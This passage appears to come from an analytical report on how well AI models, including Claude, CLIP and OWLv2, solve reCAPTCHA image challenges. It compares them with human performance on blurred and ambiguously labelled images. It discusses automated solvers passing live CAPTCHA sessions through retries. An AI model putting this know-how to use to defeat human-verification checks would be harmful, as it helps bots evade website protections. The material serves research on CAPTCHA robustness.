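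The researchers' description of the errors allows a rough check of the implied tile accuracies. Claude failed nine of the 200 separate-photograph challenges, getting one or two tiles wrong in each. It therefore got between 9 and 18 of the 1,800 tiles wrong, for a tile accuracy of 99.0% to 99.5%. It failed 99 of the cut-up photographs, mostly by one to three tiles. If it averaged two wrong tiles per failure, it got 198 of 3,200 tiles wrong, for a tile accuracy of 94%, a little below the implied 96%.

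Both figures make the task look easier than it is, because most of the sixteen tiles are plainly sky, road or motorcycle. If only four tiles in each photograph are in doubt and Claude gets all the others right, its accuracy on the doubtful tiles is the fourth root of 50.5%, or 84%. If only two are in doubt, it is 71%.

Claude's seven-point lead over OWLv2 on cut-up photographs could also plausibly be due to chance, because the samples are so small. Its lead over CLIP on separate photographs, at more than 37 points, is far too large to be due to chance.

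### The rider and the pole

On photographs cut into tiles, most of Claude's mistakes were at the edge of an object it had correctly identified. Some were on tiles that the object barely entered. Others depended on a convention, such as whether to include a second motorcycle far in the background.

Seven of Claude's nine failures on separate photographs were also disagreements with the annotator, here over what counts as a bus or a car. They involved unusual vehicles, such as box trucks, or vehicles only partly in the picture. If the annotator had agreed with Claude in all seven cases, Claude would have scored 99%.

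A motorcycle's rider raises the same difficulty but can affect more tiles. The instruction to select all squares with motorcycles doesn't mention people, so someone who reads it literally leaves out a tile that shows only the rider's head, while someone who thinks of the motorcycle and rider as one object includes it. If the rider's head and shoulders fill two tiles, two people who see the same things can give answers that differ by two tiles.

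When a CAPTCHA asks for traffic lights, people may not know whether the pole counts. For *User Perception of CAPTCHAs*, Reddy and Cheng (2024) surveyed 150 Mechanical Turk workers and 109 computer science students and asked why they failed CAPTCHAs on the first attempt. When asked to click all the stoplights, one respondent didn't know whether to include "the little bit on a square that is part of it". Another said they usually failed picture CAPTCHAs because they missed one of the squares.

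The first of these two people saw the tile but didn't know the rule, so a clearer instruction, such as "include the pole", would solve the problem. The second may have overlooked a tile, which a clearer instruction wouldn't prevent. Other respondents blamed blurred pictures, carelessness or rushing.

Reddy and Cheng report that users often have trouble deciding whether to select tiles that show only a small part of the object, but they give no count. In the survey, 28% of respondents said they always solved a CAPTCHA on the first attempt, and 69% said they frequently did. The question covered every kind of CAPTCHA, including distorted text, so the answers don't show how much of the difficulty came from these tiles.

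Reddy and Cheng also suggest, without direct evidence, that services may keep their instructions vague on purpose to make the test harder for programs. This would work only if people tended to guess the same unstated rule and programs didn't, and the respondent with the stoplights shows that people can't always guess it.

### One annotator, and no human score

Sivakorn and Gottlieb didn't ask anyone else to solve their 1,000 challenges, so their results can't show whether people would do better than Claude. The reference answers came from a single annotator, and nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. If two careful people chose exactly the same tiles in only 75% of the cut-up photographs, even a program with perfect perception would score well below 100%.

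Claude was instructed to select any tile with a visible trace of the object, so if the annotator ignored slivers, Claude would have failed challenges by following its instructions. The researchers tuned these instructions and chose the thresholds for CLIP and OWLv2 using the same challenges they then scored. This probably raised the scores a little, since the settings could fit one annotator's habits.

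*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 50,000 puzzles for training AI models, provides the closest substitute for the missing human score. Two people who hadn't seen the formats before attempted 4,000 of the puzzles, including 200 photographs cut into sixteen or twenty-five tiles. Two annotators had independently marked the correct tiles, with a third opinion where they disagreed, and an answer counted only if it matched the marked tiles exactly.

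| | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-up photograph | 73.5% | 9% | 12.5% | 12% |
| Nine separate photographs | 65.5% | 64% | 62.5% | 39.5% |

The two people tested failed more than a quarter of the photographs split into tiles. Carelessness or trouble with the mouse can't explain much of this, because they scored 98% on a puzzle that asked them to click one named object among six. The most likely cause is the edges of objects, where Zhang and colleagues say solvers have to "judge borderline cells".

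People still did about six times as well as the best model, which is good evidence that they share some sense of where an object ends, or at least locate its edges better than those models did. It doesn't show that people would beat Claude Sonnet 5's 50.5%. That model is newer, and it was tested on real reCAPTCHA photographs with no more than sixteen tiles. It also only had to list the right tiles, whereas the models in the other test had to click on them and press a button. It may turn out to be right to compare a person's 73.5% with Claude's 50.5%, but nobody has tested both on the same pictures.

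People scored only 65.5% on separate photographs, their lowest score on any of the twenty puzzle types, and GPT-5.4 almost matched them. Zhang and colleagues suggest "genuine ambiguity" about which pictures contain the object. Incomplete labels may also have lowered the human score, because the program that built the puzzles took its answers from existing labels in a public collection of reCAPTCHA images. If a picture labelled "crosswalk" also contains a car, a person who correctly selects it in a car challenge may be marked wrong. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's annotator looked at each finished challenge, which should have avoided many such errors.

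An earlier test suggests that models also do badly at the edges because they tend to select rectangular blocks of tiles. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, three older models attempted live reCAPTCHA challenges and had success rates of 0% to 2% on cut-up photographs. They nearly always selected a perfect rectangle, whatever the object's shape. The researchers said they found these challenges easier than separate photographs, because spotting one matching tile helped them find the ones next to it. This is anecdotal, and Roundtable builds a rival way to verify people, but Zhang and colleagues' two solvers also did somewhat better on cut-up photographs than on separate ones.

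### Why 92.6% of sessions passed

Sivakorn and Gottlieb also ran CLIP and OWLv2 on live websites, using CLIP for separate photographs and OWLv2 for cut-up ones. Their solver passed 463 of 500 sessions, or 92.6%, although neither model had solved more than 58% of the saved challenges. They attribute the difference to leniency, saying that reCAPTCHA allows for human ambiguity and may, for example, accept a motorcycle answer that includes the rider. This contradicts their statement elsewhere in the paper that their all-or-nothing scoring mirrors reCAPTCHA's own rule.

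Retries are a simpler explanation. The solver could attempt up to 20 challenges per session, and two-thirds of those it received were cut-up photographs. On the saved challenges, it solved 43.5% of the cut-up photographs and 58% of the rest, so it would answer about 48% of this mix correctly. If one correct answer were enough and attempts were independent, it would fail all 20 about once in half a million sessions. Even if every challenge were a cut-up photograph, it would fail about once in 90,000 sessions.

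The researchers make a similar calculation as an illustration, in which five attempts at 43.5% give a pass rate of 94.3%. Its closeness to 92.6% is a coincidence, because the solver had up to 20 attempts.

Retries are therefore more than enough to explain why so many sessions passed, but they don't explain why 37 failed. Leniency doesn't explain the failures either, because it would make them even rarer. It would also make sessions shorter, but the 500 sessions already took longer than expected. At 48% accuracy, a session that ended with the first correct answer would take 2.1 challenges on average, while these took 5.9.

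The most likely reason is that reCAPTCHA often required more than one correct answer. If the solver's accuracy was the same on live websites, it gave about three correct answers for every session it passed. In a simple model where the service always requires two correct answers in a row, the solver would pass 98% of sessions and need about six challenges in each, which is close to what happened. If the service required three in a row, the solver would pass only 75%.

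No fixed rule fits every session, since some ended after a single challenge. Half of the successful sessions took three challenges or fewer, while nearly all the failed ones ran to the limit of 20. This suggests that the service required much more in some sessions than in others. In an extreme case, Plesner and colleagues' solver passed 20 sessions fairly easily and then failed the next after about 200 challenges.

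Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the failures to this suspicion in one passage, but also call cut-up photographs the main cause. Sessions with only separate photographs passed 99.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% for sessions where at least half, but not all, of the challenges were cut-up photographs.

That comparison is weaker than it appears, because a session that passes on its first challenge can't contain a mixture, so the mixed group leaves out all the quickest successes. The service may also give cut-up photographs to visitors it has already flagged as suspicious. Sessions with only cut-up photographs should have been the hardest, but they passed 88.4% of the time, slightly more often than the mixed ones. OWLv2's mistakes must have made sessions longer, but with 20 attempts they can't have caused many failures unless the service also required several correct answers.

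None of this rules out leniency. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues found that a reCAPTCHA answer could pass with one mistake, but Google removed that allowance after they reported it. Google later rejected nearly all the deliberate mistakes that Hossen and colleagues submitted, but those were in challenges that replace each picture after a click, not at the edges of a photograph cut into tiles.

People's results on live websites give some support to the idea that Google grades leniently. University visitors scored 93% in *Dazed & Confused*, and paid workers scored 81% in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. Both scores are higher than the 65.5% and 73.5% that people scored under Zhang and colleagues' strict grading. Google may have forgiven some mistakes at the edges of objects, but its pictures may also have been easier, or its reference answers closer to what most people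 choose.

Claude's few live attempts add little further support. Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that it consistently passed sessions with a single challenge, including cut-up photographs, although it had solved only half of the saved cut-up photographs. But a wrong answer normally brings another challenge, so single-challenge sessions are mostly those in which the first answer was accepted. Claude was also slow, averaging 84 seconds per cut-up photograph, and longer sessions often expired before it finished, so the researchers didn't calculate a session pass rate for it.

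A person could test this directly, and fairly simply, by answering cut-up photographs on a live website, sometimes adding or leaving out one boundary tile and sometimes adding a tile far from the object. If the service allows for tiles that people find ambiguous, it should accept the boundary mistakes more often than the distant ones. If it accepts both equally often, it tolerates any small mistake. If it accepts neither, the solver's 92.6% came from retries.

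## The same blurred images shown to people and to networks

Researchers can measure the effect of lost detail more cleanly than the effect of an unclear boundary, because they can take a photograph whose subject nobody disputes, blur it by a known amount, and show it to both people and networks. If people could still recognise blurred pictures that networks could not, a website could keep programs out by blurring its pictures.

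Most of these experiments use Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve, so a pixel at distance *d* has a weight proportional to e^(−*d*²/2σ²). Sigma (σ), the width of the curve in pixels, sets the strength of the blur, and pixels more than 3σ away have almost no effect.

Averaging removes fine detail first. A pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats *k* times across a picture *N* pixels wide keeps a share e^(−2π²σ²*k*²/*N*²) of its contrast. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a blur of σ = 8 leaves 80% of the contrast in stripes that repeat three times, 40% in those that repeat six times and 3% in those that repeat twelve times. Fur, lettering and wheel spokes disappear, while the broad shape of a dog or a bus remains. The effect depends on σ relative to the picture's width, so σ = 8 on this picture has the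 same effect as σ = 3.6 on one 100 pixels wide.

### IMAGINATION, a CAPTCHA made of distorted pictures

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University built a CAPTCHA on the idea that people cope better with distorted pictures than machines do. Their system, IMAGINATION, first shows eight pictures joined into one, and the visitor clicks near the centre of any of them. It then shows that picture distorted, with a list of words, and the visitor chooses the word that fits. The visitor must complete both steps twice.

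*Image-based CAPTCHA generation system*, a patent by Wang, Datta and Li (2011), describes how IMAGINATION distorts pictures. It imitates a picture's colours with dots of a few other colours (dithering), reduces the number of shades, adds noise, swaps colours, and cuts and resizes parts of the picture. The patent does not list Gaussian blur among these distortions. Single distortions didn't fool the image-matching program used as a test attacker, so the designers combined distortions into 11 mixtures and kept four.

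That program had the original pictures and their labels, and it compared the distorted picture with each original to find the source, without recognising objects. The designers kept a mixture only if the program's chance of finding the original stayed below a set limit.

Five people labelled 64 distorted pictures each and got 95% right. In a separate test, 90% of clicks landed close enough to a picture's centre. If mistakes are independent, a visitor would pass the whole test 73% of the time, or (0.95 × 0.90)². A program that clicked at random and guessed among 15 words would pass about once in 1.6 million attempts. Wang and colleagues report no success rate for a program that tries to recognise what a picture shows.

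In *Exploiting the human-machine gap in image recognition for designing CAPTCHAs* (2009), Datta, Li and Wang varied the kind and strength of the distortions and compared people with image-matching programs. They concluded that the right distortions could make pictures harder for programs without affecting people. In *Machines can't replicate human image recognition, yet* (2009), the university said the study had proved that programs could not recognise distorted images, but acknowledged that the range of human users was limited.

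The study is good evidence only about the image-matching programs of its time. Wang thought machines might eventually catch up by learning from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, which is roughly how neural networks caught up.

### Ten breeds of dog

*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested whether people still had an advantage over networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. The photographs showed ten breeds of dog, because similar classes make the task harder. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers studied 250 examples and then sorted other photographs by breed, with no time limit and the examples available on screen. Half of the 200 test photographs had Gaussian blur at five levels, with σ from 2 to 10 pixels, and the other half had random noise at five levels.

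On sharp photographs, people got 92.9% right, excluding one who scored 8%, and the three networks did about as well. On blurred and noisy photographs, people did much better than the networks. They still did better after the researchers further trained the networks on blurred or noisy copies of the examples. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' fell faster with noise.

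The procedure may have exaggerated people's lead. The researchers showed each photograph at its strongest distortion first. If the answer was right, they counted the weaker levels as right too, and if it was wrong, they showed a slightly clearer version later. A person guessing among ten breeds has a 10% chance of being right on the first showing, but a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one right answer by the fifth, which has the weakest blur. Someone who noticed a photograph coming back could also infer that their earlier answer was wrong.

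Dodge and Karam tested the networks in the same way to keep the comparison fair, but a network can't draw that inference. Under strong distortion, the networks without extra training also gave nearly every picture the same one or two labels, so repeated attempts helped them less. Neither problem affects the results at the strongest level of distortion, where people and networks had only one attempt.

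The networks also had only 250 example photographs for their extra training, which may have been too few to show what a network can do with blurred pictures.

### One glance at each picture

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed each photograph to a person only once and used 16 everyday categories, such as car, bicycle, dog and bottle. A photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200 milliseconds. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click a category.

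The short glimpse was meant to make the comparison fairer. These networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas the brain can use feedback to refine its first impressions. The noise pattern interrupts that feedback as much as possible.

The researchers tested twelve kinds of distortion and collected 82,880 answers. Six people took the blur test, and each saw 160 photographs at each of eight levels, from no blur to σ = 40. At the strongest blur, even stripes that repeat only twice across the picture lose nearly all their contrast.

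Three networks trained only on ordinary photographs were nearly as accurate as people on greyscale and recoloured pictures, but people had a wider lead on blurred ones. As the pictures got worse, the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories, while people's answers stayed spread across them all. One network labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

The result reversed when Geirhos and colleagues trained new networks on distorted photographs from the start. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. They trained the networks on about a fifth of ImageNet rather than on 250 dogs, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2017 result.

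Their advantage disappeared when the distortion changed. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on one scored close to chance on the other. Training on eight distortions at once didn't solve this. When the researchers left out one of the two kinds of noise, the network scored only 11% to 14% on it. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

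### Why training on one distortion may not carry over

Training rewards a network for using any clue that works on the training pictures. A network trained only on pictures with black and white specks could learn to ignore extreme pixels, which doesn't help when every pixel is wrong by a moderate amount. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results.

By the same reasoning, training should help with a new distortion when that distortion preserves the clues the networks learned to use. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found that blur training often helps with other distortions. They trained eight network designs in three ways: on sharp photographs only, on mostly sharp photographs with some weak blur, and on equal numbers of photographs with σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Blur training significantly improved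 accuracy on 14 of the 19 kinds of degradation tested, including several kinds of random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Training on strong blur didn't help with fog, snow, frost or low contrast.

The likely reason is that blur removes fine detail, so the network has to learn to use coarse shapes. Recognising a coarse shape involves averaging over many pixels, which mostly cancels out random noise. If the noise is independent between pixels, averaging with a Gaussian of width σ divides it by about 2σ√π, or about 7 for σ = 2. Averaging can't remove fog, because fog reduces the contrast of coarse shapes as well as fine detail.

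Jang and Tong found direct signs of this shift in their blur-trained networks, which responded more to coarse patterns. They also used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on strong blur followed the outline more than 60% of the time, while ordinary networks mostly followed the texture. People followed the outline more often than either kind of network. Blur training gave only slight protection against noise designed to fool a particular network.

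Jang and Tong present their findings as evidence against the claim that training on one distortion doesn't carry over to others. Their results may differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues partly because of the test pictures. For their noise tests, Geirhos and colleagues reduced the pictures to 30% contrast before adding noise, and low contrast is one of the problems that training on strong blur didn't fix.

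*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that the network closest to people in its tolerance of blur had trained on sharp and blurred pictures together. Training on blurred pictures first, then sharp ones, brought little benefit. Jang and Tong had found that networks trained in that order lost the ability to recognise blurred objects once fine detail became more useful.

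Training on degraded pictures also helped Hossen and colleagues' reCAPTCHA detector, which then found many more of the objects in very noisy photographs.

### Vision-language models since 2025

In 2021, Geirhos and another group of colleagues published *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, along with a toolbox of 17 recognition tests and people's answers to them. Researchers can use the toolbox to compare new models with people without recruiting anyone. Jang and Tong used it to show that blur training made networks' answers more like people's.

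In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) ran the blur test on 14 vision-language models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The human answers came from four people who saw each greyscale photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. Each model received 160 photographs at each of eight blur levels.

Chen converted the blur levels to equivalent eyesight. Someone with 20/165 vision sees at 20 feet what a typical person sees at 165 feet. At the equivalent blur, Gemini named 61% of the photographs correctly and people named 59%. If the strongest level was σ = 40, as in 2018, this level was about σ = 7.

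Chen compared results across all the blur levels by adding up each model's loss of accuracy and dividing it by people's total loss. A ratio of 1 means that blur reduced the model's accuracy as much as it reduced people's. For seven models, including the three named above, the evidence was strong enough to place the ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. No model tolerated more blur than people did before accuracy fell halfway to the level of guessing.

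In 2018, networks trained on ordinary photographs were much less accurate than people on blurred images. The best general models now roughly match people who get a single glance, at least on these 16 categories. The comparison included only four people, so it could easily have missed small differences in either direction.

Chen also looked inside three models with publicly available weights. When a photograph was sharp, a simple classifier could identify the object from the numbers the model computed internally. Blurring the photograph removed most of this information, so the models' mistakes came at least partly from lacking the information they needed to identify the object.

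The match doesn't extend to every task, though the evidence for this is less controlled. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) examines photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. Its examples include a blurred photograph of Campbell's Chunky Chicken Corn Chowder and a blurred, rotated one of a cortisone cream. Sighted people can recognise the products, but none of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified them fully and accurately. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate, and the models are older than the leading ones in Chen's test. The four models also had to name an exact product, which is harder than choosing "bottle" from a list.

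### Whether people and models miss the same pictures

Two solvers with the same accuracy may fail on different photographs. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far their failures coincide beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their mistakes are independent, their expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A κ of 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they miss exactly the same pictures.

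In the blur test, Chen found a κ of 0.40 between two people and at most 0.35 between a model and people. If every person and model got 60 of 100 photographs right, two of them would both miss 16 by chance, about 24 at κ = 0.35, and about 26 at κ = 0.40. The model closest to people therefore shared almost as many failures with them as they shared with one another.

Microsoft's patent for Asirra proposed limiting the CAPTCHA to pictures that people recognise and programs don't. The more a program's failures overlap with people's, the fewer pictures qualify.

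However, κ doesn't reflect which wrong answer was given. A person and a model may both misidentify a truck, one as a car and the other as an oven. In 2017, Dodge and Karam compared the wrong answers themselves and found little relation between people's and networks'. Comparing their result with κ scores can't show how much has changed since then, because the two measures count different things.

### How the test affects the human score

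The experiments differ in ways that can raise or lower people's scores without any change in their eyesight.

| Experiment | Time to look | Choices | Score from guessing | Better under blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam | No limit | 10 dog breeds | 10% | People |
| Geirhos and colleagues, ordinary networks | 0.2 seconds | 16 everyday categories | 6.25% | People |
| Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on blur | 0.2 seconds | 16 everyday categories | 6.25% | Networks |
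| Chen, leading models | 0.2 seconds | 16 everyday categories | 6.25% | About level |

A visitor solving a CAPTCHA can look for much longer than 0.2 seconds. The extra time lets a person compare possible readings of a vague shape, though it can't restore the detail that blur removed. People therefore probably scored lower in the quick tests than they would on a website. A short viewing time makes sense for studying the early stages of vision, as Dodge and Karam did in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), but it makes the results less useful for predicting how visitors would do.

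The size of the picture on the screen also matters. Geirhos and colleagues showed pictures about 6.4 cm wide from a distance of 123 cm. If a picture is small or far away, a person can't see its finest details, while a program still receives every pixel. Enlarging the picture removes that disadvantage but doesn't restore what the blur destroyed.

People with poor eyesight face a similar disadvantage even when the picture is sharp. Someone with 20/165 vision would recognise about 59% of the sharp photographs at that size and viewing time, according to Chen's conversion. Gemini recognised 98–99% of them, even when instructed to answer as a person with that eyesight. Chen warns that blurred pictures only approximate real low vision, so the 59% is a rough estimate.

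Having fewer choices raises the score because more guesses are right by chance. If a person recognises a share *r* of the pictures and guesses at random on the rest, their score with *n* choices is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. By this formula, a person who scores 59% with 16 choices recognised 56% of the pictures, and would score 61% with ten choices and 78% with two.

The formula assumes that the choices are equally easy to tell apart, but often they aren't. A car and a dog have different outlines, which remain visible through a fair amount of blur, while some dog breeds differ mainly in their coats and markings, which that much blur hides. Blur of the same width can therefore reduce accuracy much more in a test of dog breeds than in one of everyday objects.

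### Blurred CAPTCHAs

No published experiment appears to have given the same blurred picture CAPTCHAs to people and to networks. The closest is Uppur, Kumar and Agarwal's (2026) test on distorted text, in *Improving CAPTCHA Robustness via Controlled Image Corruptions*. They added seven kinds of corruption at five strengths and showed the results to 23 people aged 20 to 25 and to two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the corruptions were motion blur, which smears a picture in one direction, and zoom blur, which smears it outwards from the centre.

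| Strength | Motion blur: people | Motion blur: models | Zoom blur: people | Zoom blur: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 62.5% | 81.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 25% | 65.2% | 25% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 25% | 65.2% | 25% |

Without corruption, people read every image correctly and the models read 90%. Strong motion blur therefore cost people 13 points and the models 65.

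The models' percentages in the table are all multiples of 12.5, so each is probably based on only eight answers. Even with so few answers, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the models' two right out of eight and people's 87% under the strongest motion blur, but it could explain the gap under the strongest zoom blur. Each figure also comes from very few images, so one unusually hard string could have changed it considerably.

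Uppur and colleagues suggest that similar corruptions might strengthen picture CAPTCHAs, but they didn't test any. Their result may not apply to pictures, because one misread character makes the whole string wrong, whereas a person or program can recognise a bus without seeing every part of it. Both models are also older than the ones that did about as well as people in Chen's test.

The results for ordinary photographs give a rough idea of how people and Gemini would do on a grid of separate pictures. Suppose a website blurred nine tiles as much as Chen's photographs at 20/165 and asked whether each tile contained the object. By the guessing formula, people would judge 78% of the tiles correctly and Gemini 79%. If mistakes on different tiles were independent, people would pass 11% of challenges and Gemini 12%, so both would fail most challenges and the blur would give people no advantage.

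A milder blur would make the challenges easier for people, but probably for Gemini too. To pass 80% of challenges, people would have to judge 97.5% of the tiles correctly. By the same formula, the blur would have to be weak enough for them to name about 95% of photographs in the 16-category test. A model that keeps up with people at stronger blur is unlikely to fall far behind them at that level. An older classifier trained only on sharp pictures might fall far behind, at least until its owner retrained it.

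The main uncertainty is how much better people would do with a longer look. The 78% per-tile estimate is based on people who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, and website visitors would probably do better. But with the stronger blur, they would need to get 97.5% of tiles right to solve four in five challenges, and the models would have to stay far below that to keep programs out.

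## Images on which people disagree about the label

Attentive people label ambiguous images differently, and a sharper copy doesn't resolve the disagreement as it can with a blurred photograph. Someone still has to choose the reference answer, and that choice can give a program a higher score than people even if the program is no better at recognizing images.

### What a split does to the score

Suppose 70% of people would select a certain tile, 30% would not, and the reference answer follows the majority. A person picked at random is right 70% of the time, while a program that always gives the majority's answer is right 100% of the time. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time, because both select the tile with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and neither does with probability 0.3² = 0.09.

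If a challenge contains two such tiles, a person has to match the majority on both, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), while the program still scores 100%.

| People who agree with the reference answer | One such tile | Two such tiles | Three such tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |

The program can recognize objects less accurately than people and still pass about as many challenges. Suppose people never misjudge a clear tile, while the program fails 10% of challenges because it misses objects. If 20% of challenges contain two tiles on which people split 70 to 30, people pass 89.8% of challenges (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7²) and the program passes 90%.

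These figures assume that a person's choices on the two tiles are independent, but they often aren't. If a motorcycle's rider fills both tiles, anyone who counts the rider as part of the motorcycle selects both, so 70% of people pass instead of 49%.

They also assume that the majority sets the reference answer. If one randomly chosen annotator sets it instead, the program is right on a tile 70% of the time and another person 58% of the time, so the program's lead shrinks from 30 points to 12. If the service accepts either answer, the lead disappears.

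Finally, the program has to predict what the majority would choose. It can learn to do this without any record of votes. If 70% of the training examples that resemble a tile are labeled "motorcycle", a program trained to minimize errors will answer "motorcycle" every time.

### Learning the labellers' habits

Each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to test classifiers, has one reference label out of 1,000. ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and asked people to confirm that the pictures showed it. A photograph of a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard therefore got the label of whichever object they had searched for.

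Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) rechecked ImageNet labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They kept the original label wherever their models all agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 photographs, five people decided which candidate labels were present, looking at up to eight at a time. About 29% of the re-annotated photographs had more than one valid label, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has near-duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook".

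By the new labels, ImageNet's original ones were right only 90.0% of the time. Two models scored slightly higher, at just over 90.5%.

Beyer and colleagues then tested whether models had learned the labellers' habits. They compared the models with a hypothetical program that picks at random from all the valid labels for a photograph. When the original label was "desktop computer", this program would pick it only 29.9% of the time, because most of those photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two leading models picked it 71.1% of the time. When the original label was "cucumber", the program would pick it 74.2% of the time, and the better of the two models picked it 93.2% of the time.

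The models outscored a program that already knows every object in the images, so they must have been better at guessing which valid label ImageNet's makers had chosen. Some of this guessing may be sensible, since a person would also tend to name the most prominent object. But the researchers attribute the lead to biases in the labelling, and conclude that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting them.

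Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 photographs with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of photographs had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

Their results also show a network repeating the labellers' mistakes. EVA-02, one of the models trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% by the original labels and 91.4% by the new ones, even though the new scoring accepts any valid label. The published breakdown implies that EVA-02 gave the original label for at least a third of the roughly 4,150 photographs where the annotators had replaced that label with others. With 1,000 classes, chance can't explain this. Look-alike classes, such as two species of desert snake, may have misled both the network and the original labellers, but the network may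 also have learned the labellers' errors in training. GPT-5.4, a general vision-language model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6% with the new labels.

Even the share of photographs with several valid labels depends on the annotators. Volkov and colleagues put it at 14.9% in the 2020 relabelling, less than half their own figure. Their annotators first marked every object they could find, but the result depended on how hard each of them looked, so they switched to marking only what a person notices at once.

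### People and models when every valid label counts

A fair comparison between people and models has to accept every valid label for an image. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a year-long comparison that did this. Three of the researchers first reviewed every answer that 72 models had given for about 40,000 photographs and marked each as right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label. Accepting all the correct labels raised the typical model's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, so a large share of the models' apparent errors were correct answers.

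Five of the researchers then took the test on 2,000 photographs. Half came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's authors had collected earlier by closely following ImageNet's method. The participants had trained for weeks on other pictures, written a guide to the classes and consulted a dog show judge. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph.

The five people scored from 91.9% to 97.3% on the ImageNet half, and the best model scored 95.5%. On objects, excluding animals and other organisms, people scored from 97.0% to 99.1% and the model scored 95.0%. People's scores changed by at most one percentage point on the newer photographs, while the best model's score fell to 89.6%.

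People and models also failed on mostly different photographs. All five people got the same ten wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were in both sets.

Three of the participants had helped write the reference answers, which might have given them an advantage. They did not look at the images for six months before their training, and the best performer on ImageNet was not one of the three.

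By 2022 the models had caught up with people. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) studied a three-billion-parameter model that made 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 ImageNet photographs with multiple-label annotations. A panel of five reviewed all the mistakes and decided that 298 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct, the picture was unclear or the reference answer was faulty.

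That left 378 real mistakes, so disagreement over labels accounted for nearly half of the model's apparent errors. The panel classed about 40% of the real mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the model labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

Vasudevan and colleagues also compared two models with the best person from the 2020 test, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the corrected answers:

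| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Three-billion-parameter model | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups, a second model | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Overall, the second model labels 12 more photographs per 1,000 correctly than the best person, a difference close to what chance could produce. On objects, the person labels about one more photograph in 590 correctly than the model. The last column is the most relevant to street-scene CAPTCHAs, which ask about objects such as buses and bicycles rather than dog breeds. In that column, a careful person and the best model of 2022 are about equally accurate once the scoring allows for several valid labels.

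The correction may have helped the models a little. The panel reviewed only photographs on which a model had apparently failed, so any wrong labels that the model matched stayed uncorrected.

### Fifty judgements for each picture

The ImageNet studies show which labels are acceptable, but not how many people would choose each one. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements from Mechanical Turk workers, or about 51 for each image.

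These votes provide soft labels, which give each class a value equal to the share of people who chose it. If 70% of people chose "cat" and 30% chose "dog", the soft label is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". An ordinary, or hard, label for a picture of a cat is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class.

Accuracy looks only at a network's top answer, so it can't show how well the network's probabilities match a soft label. Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy instead. If a share *p* of people choose a class and the network gives that class a probability *q*, the score is the sum over all classes of

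−*p* × ln *q*.

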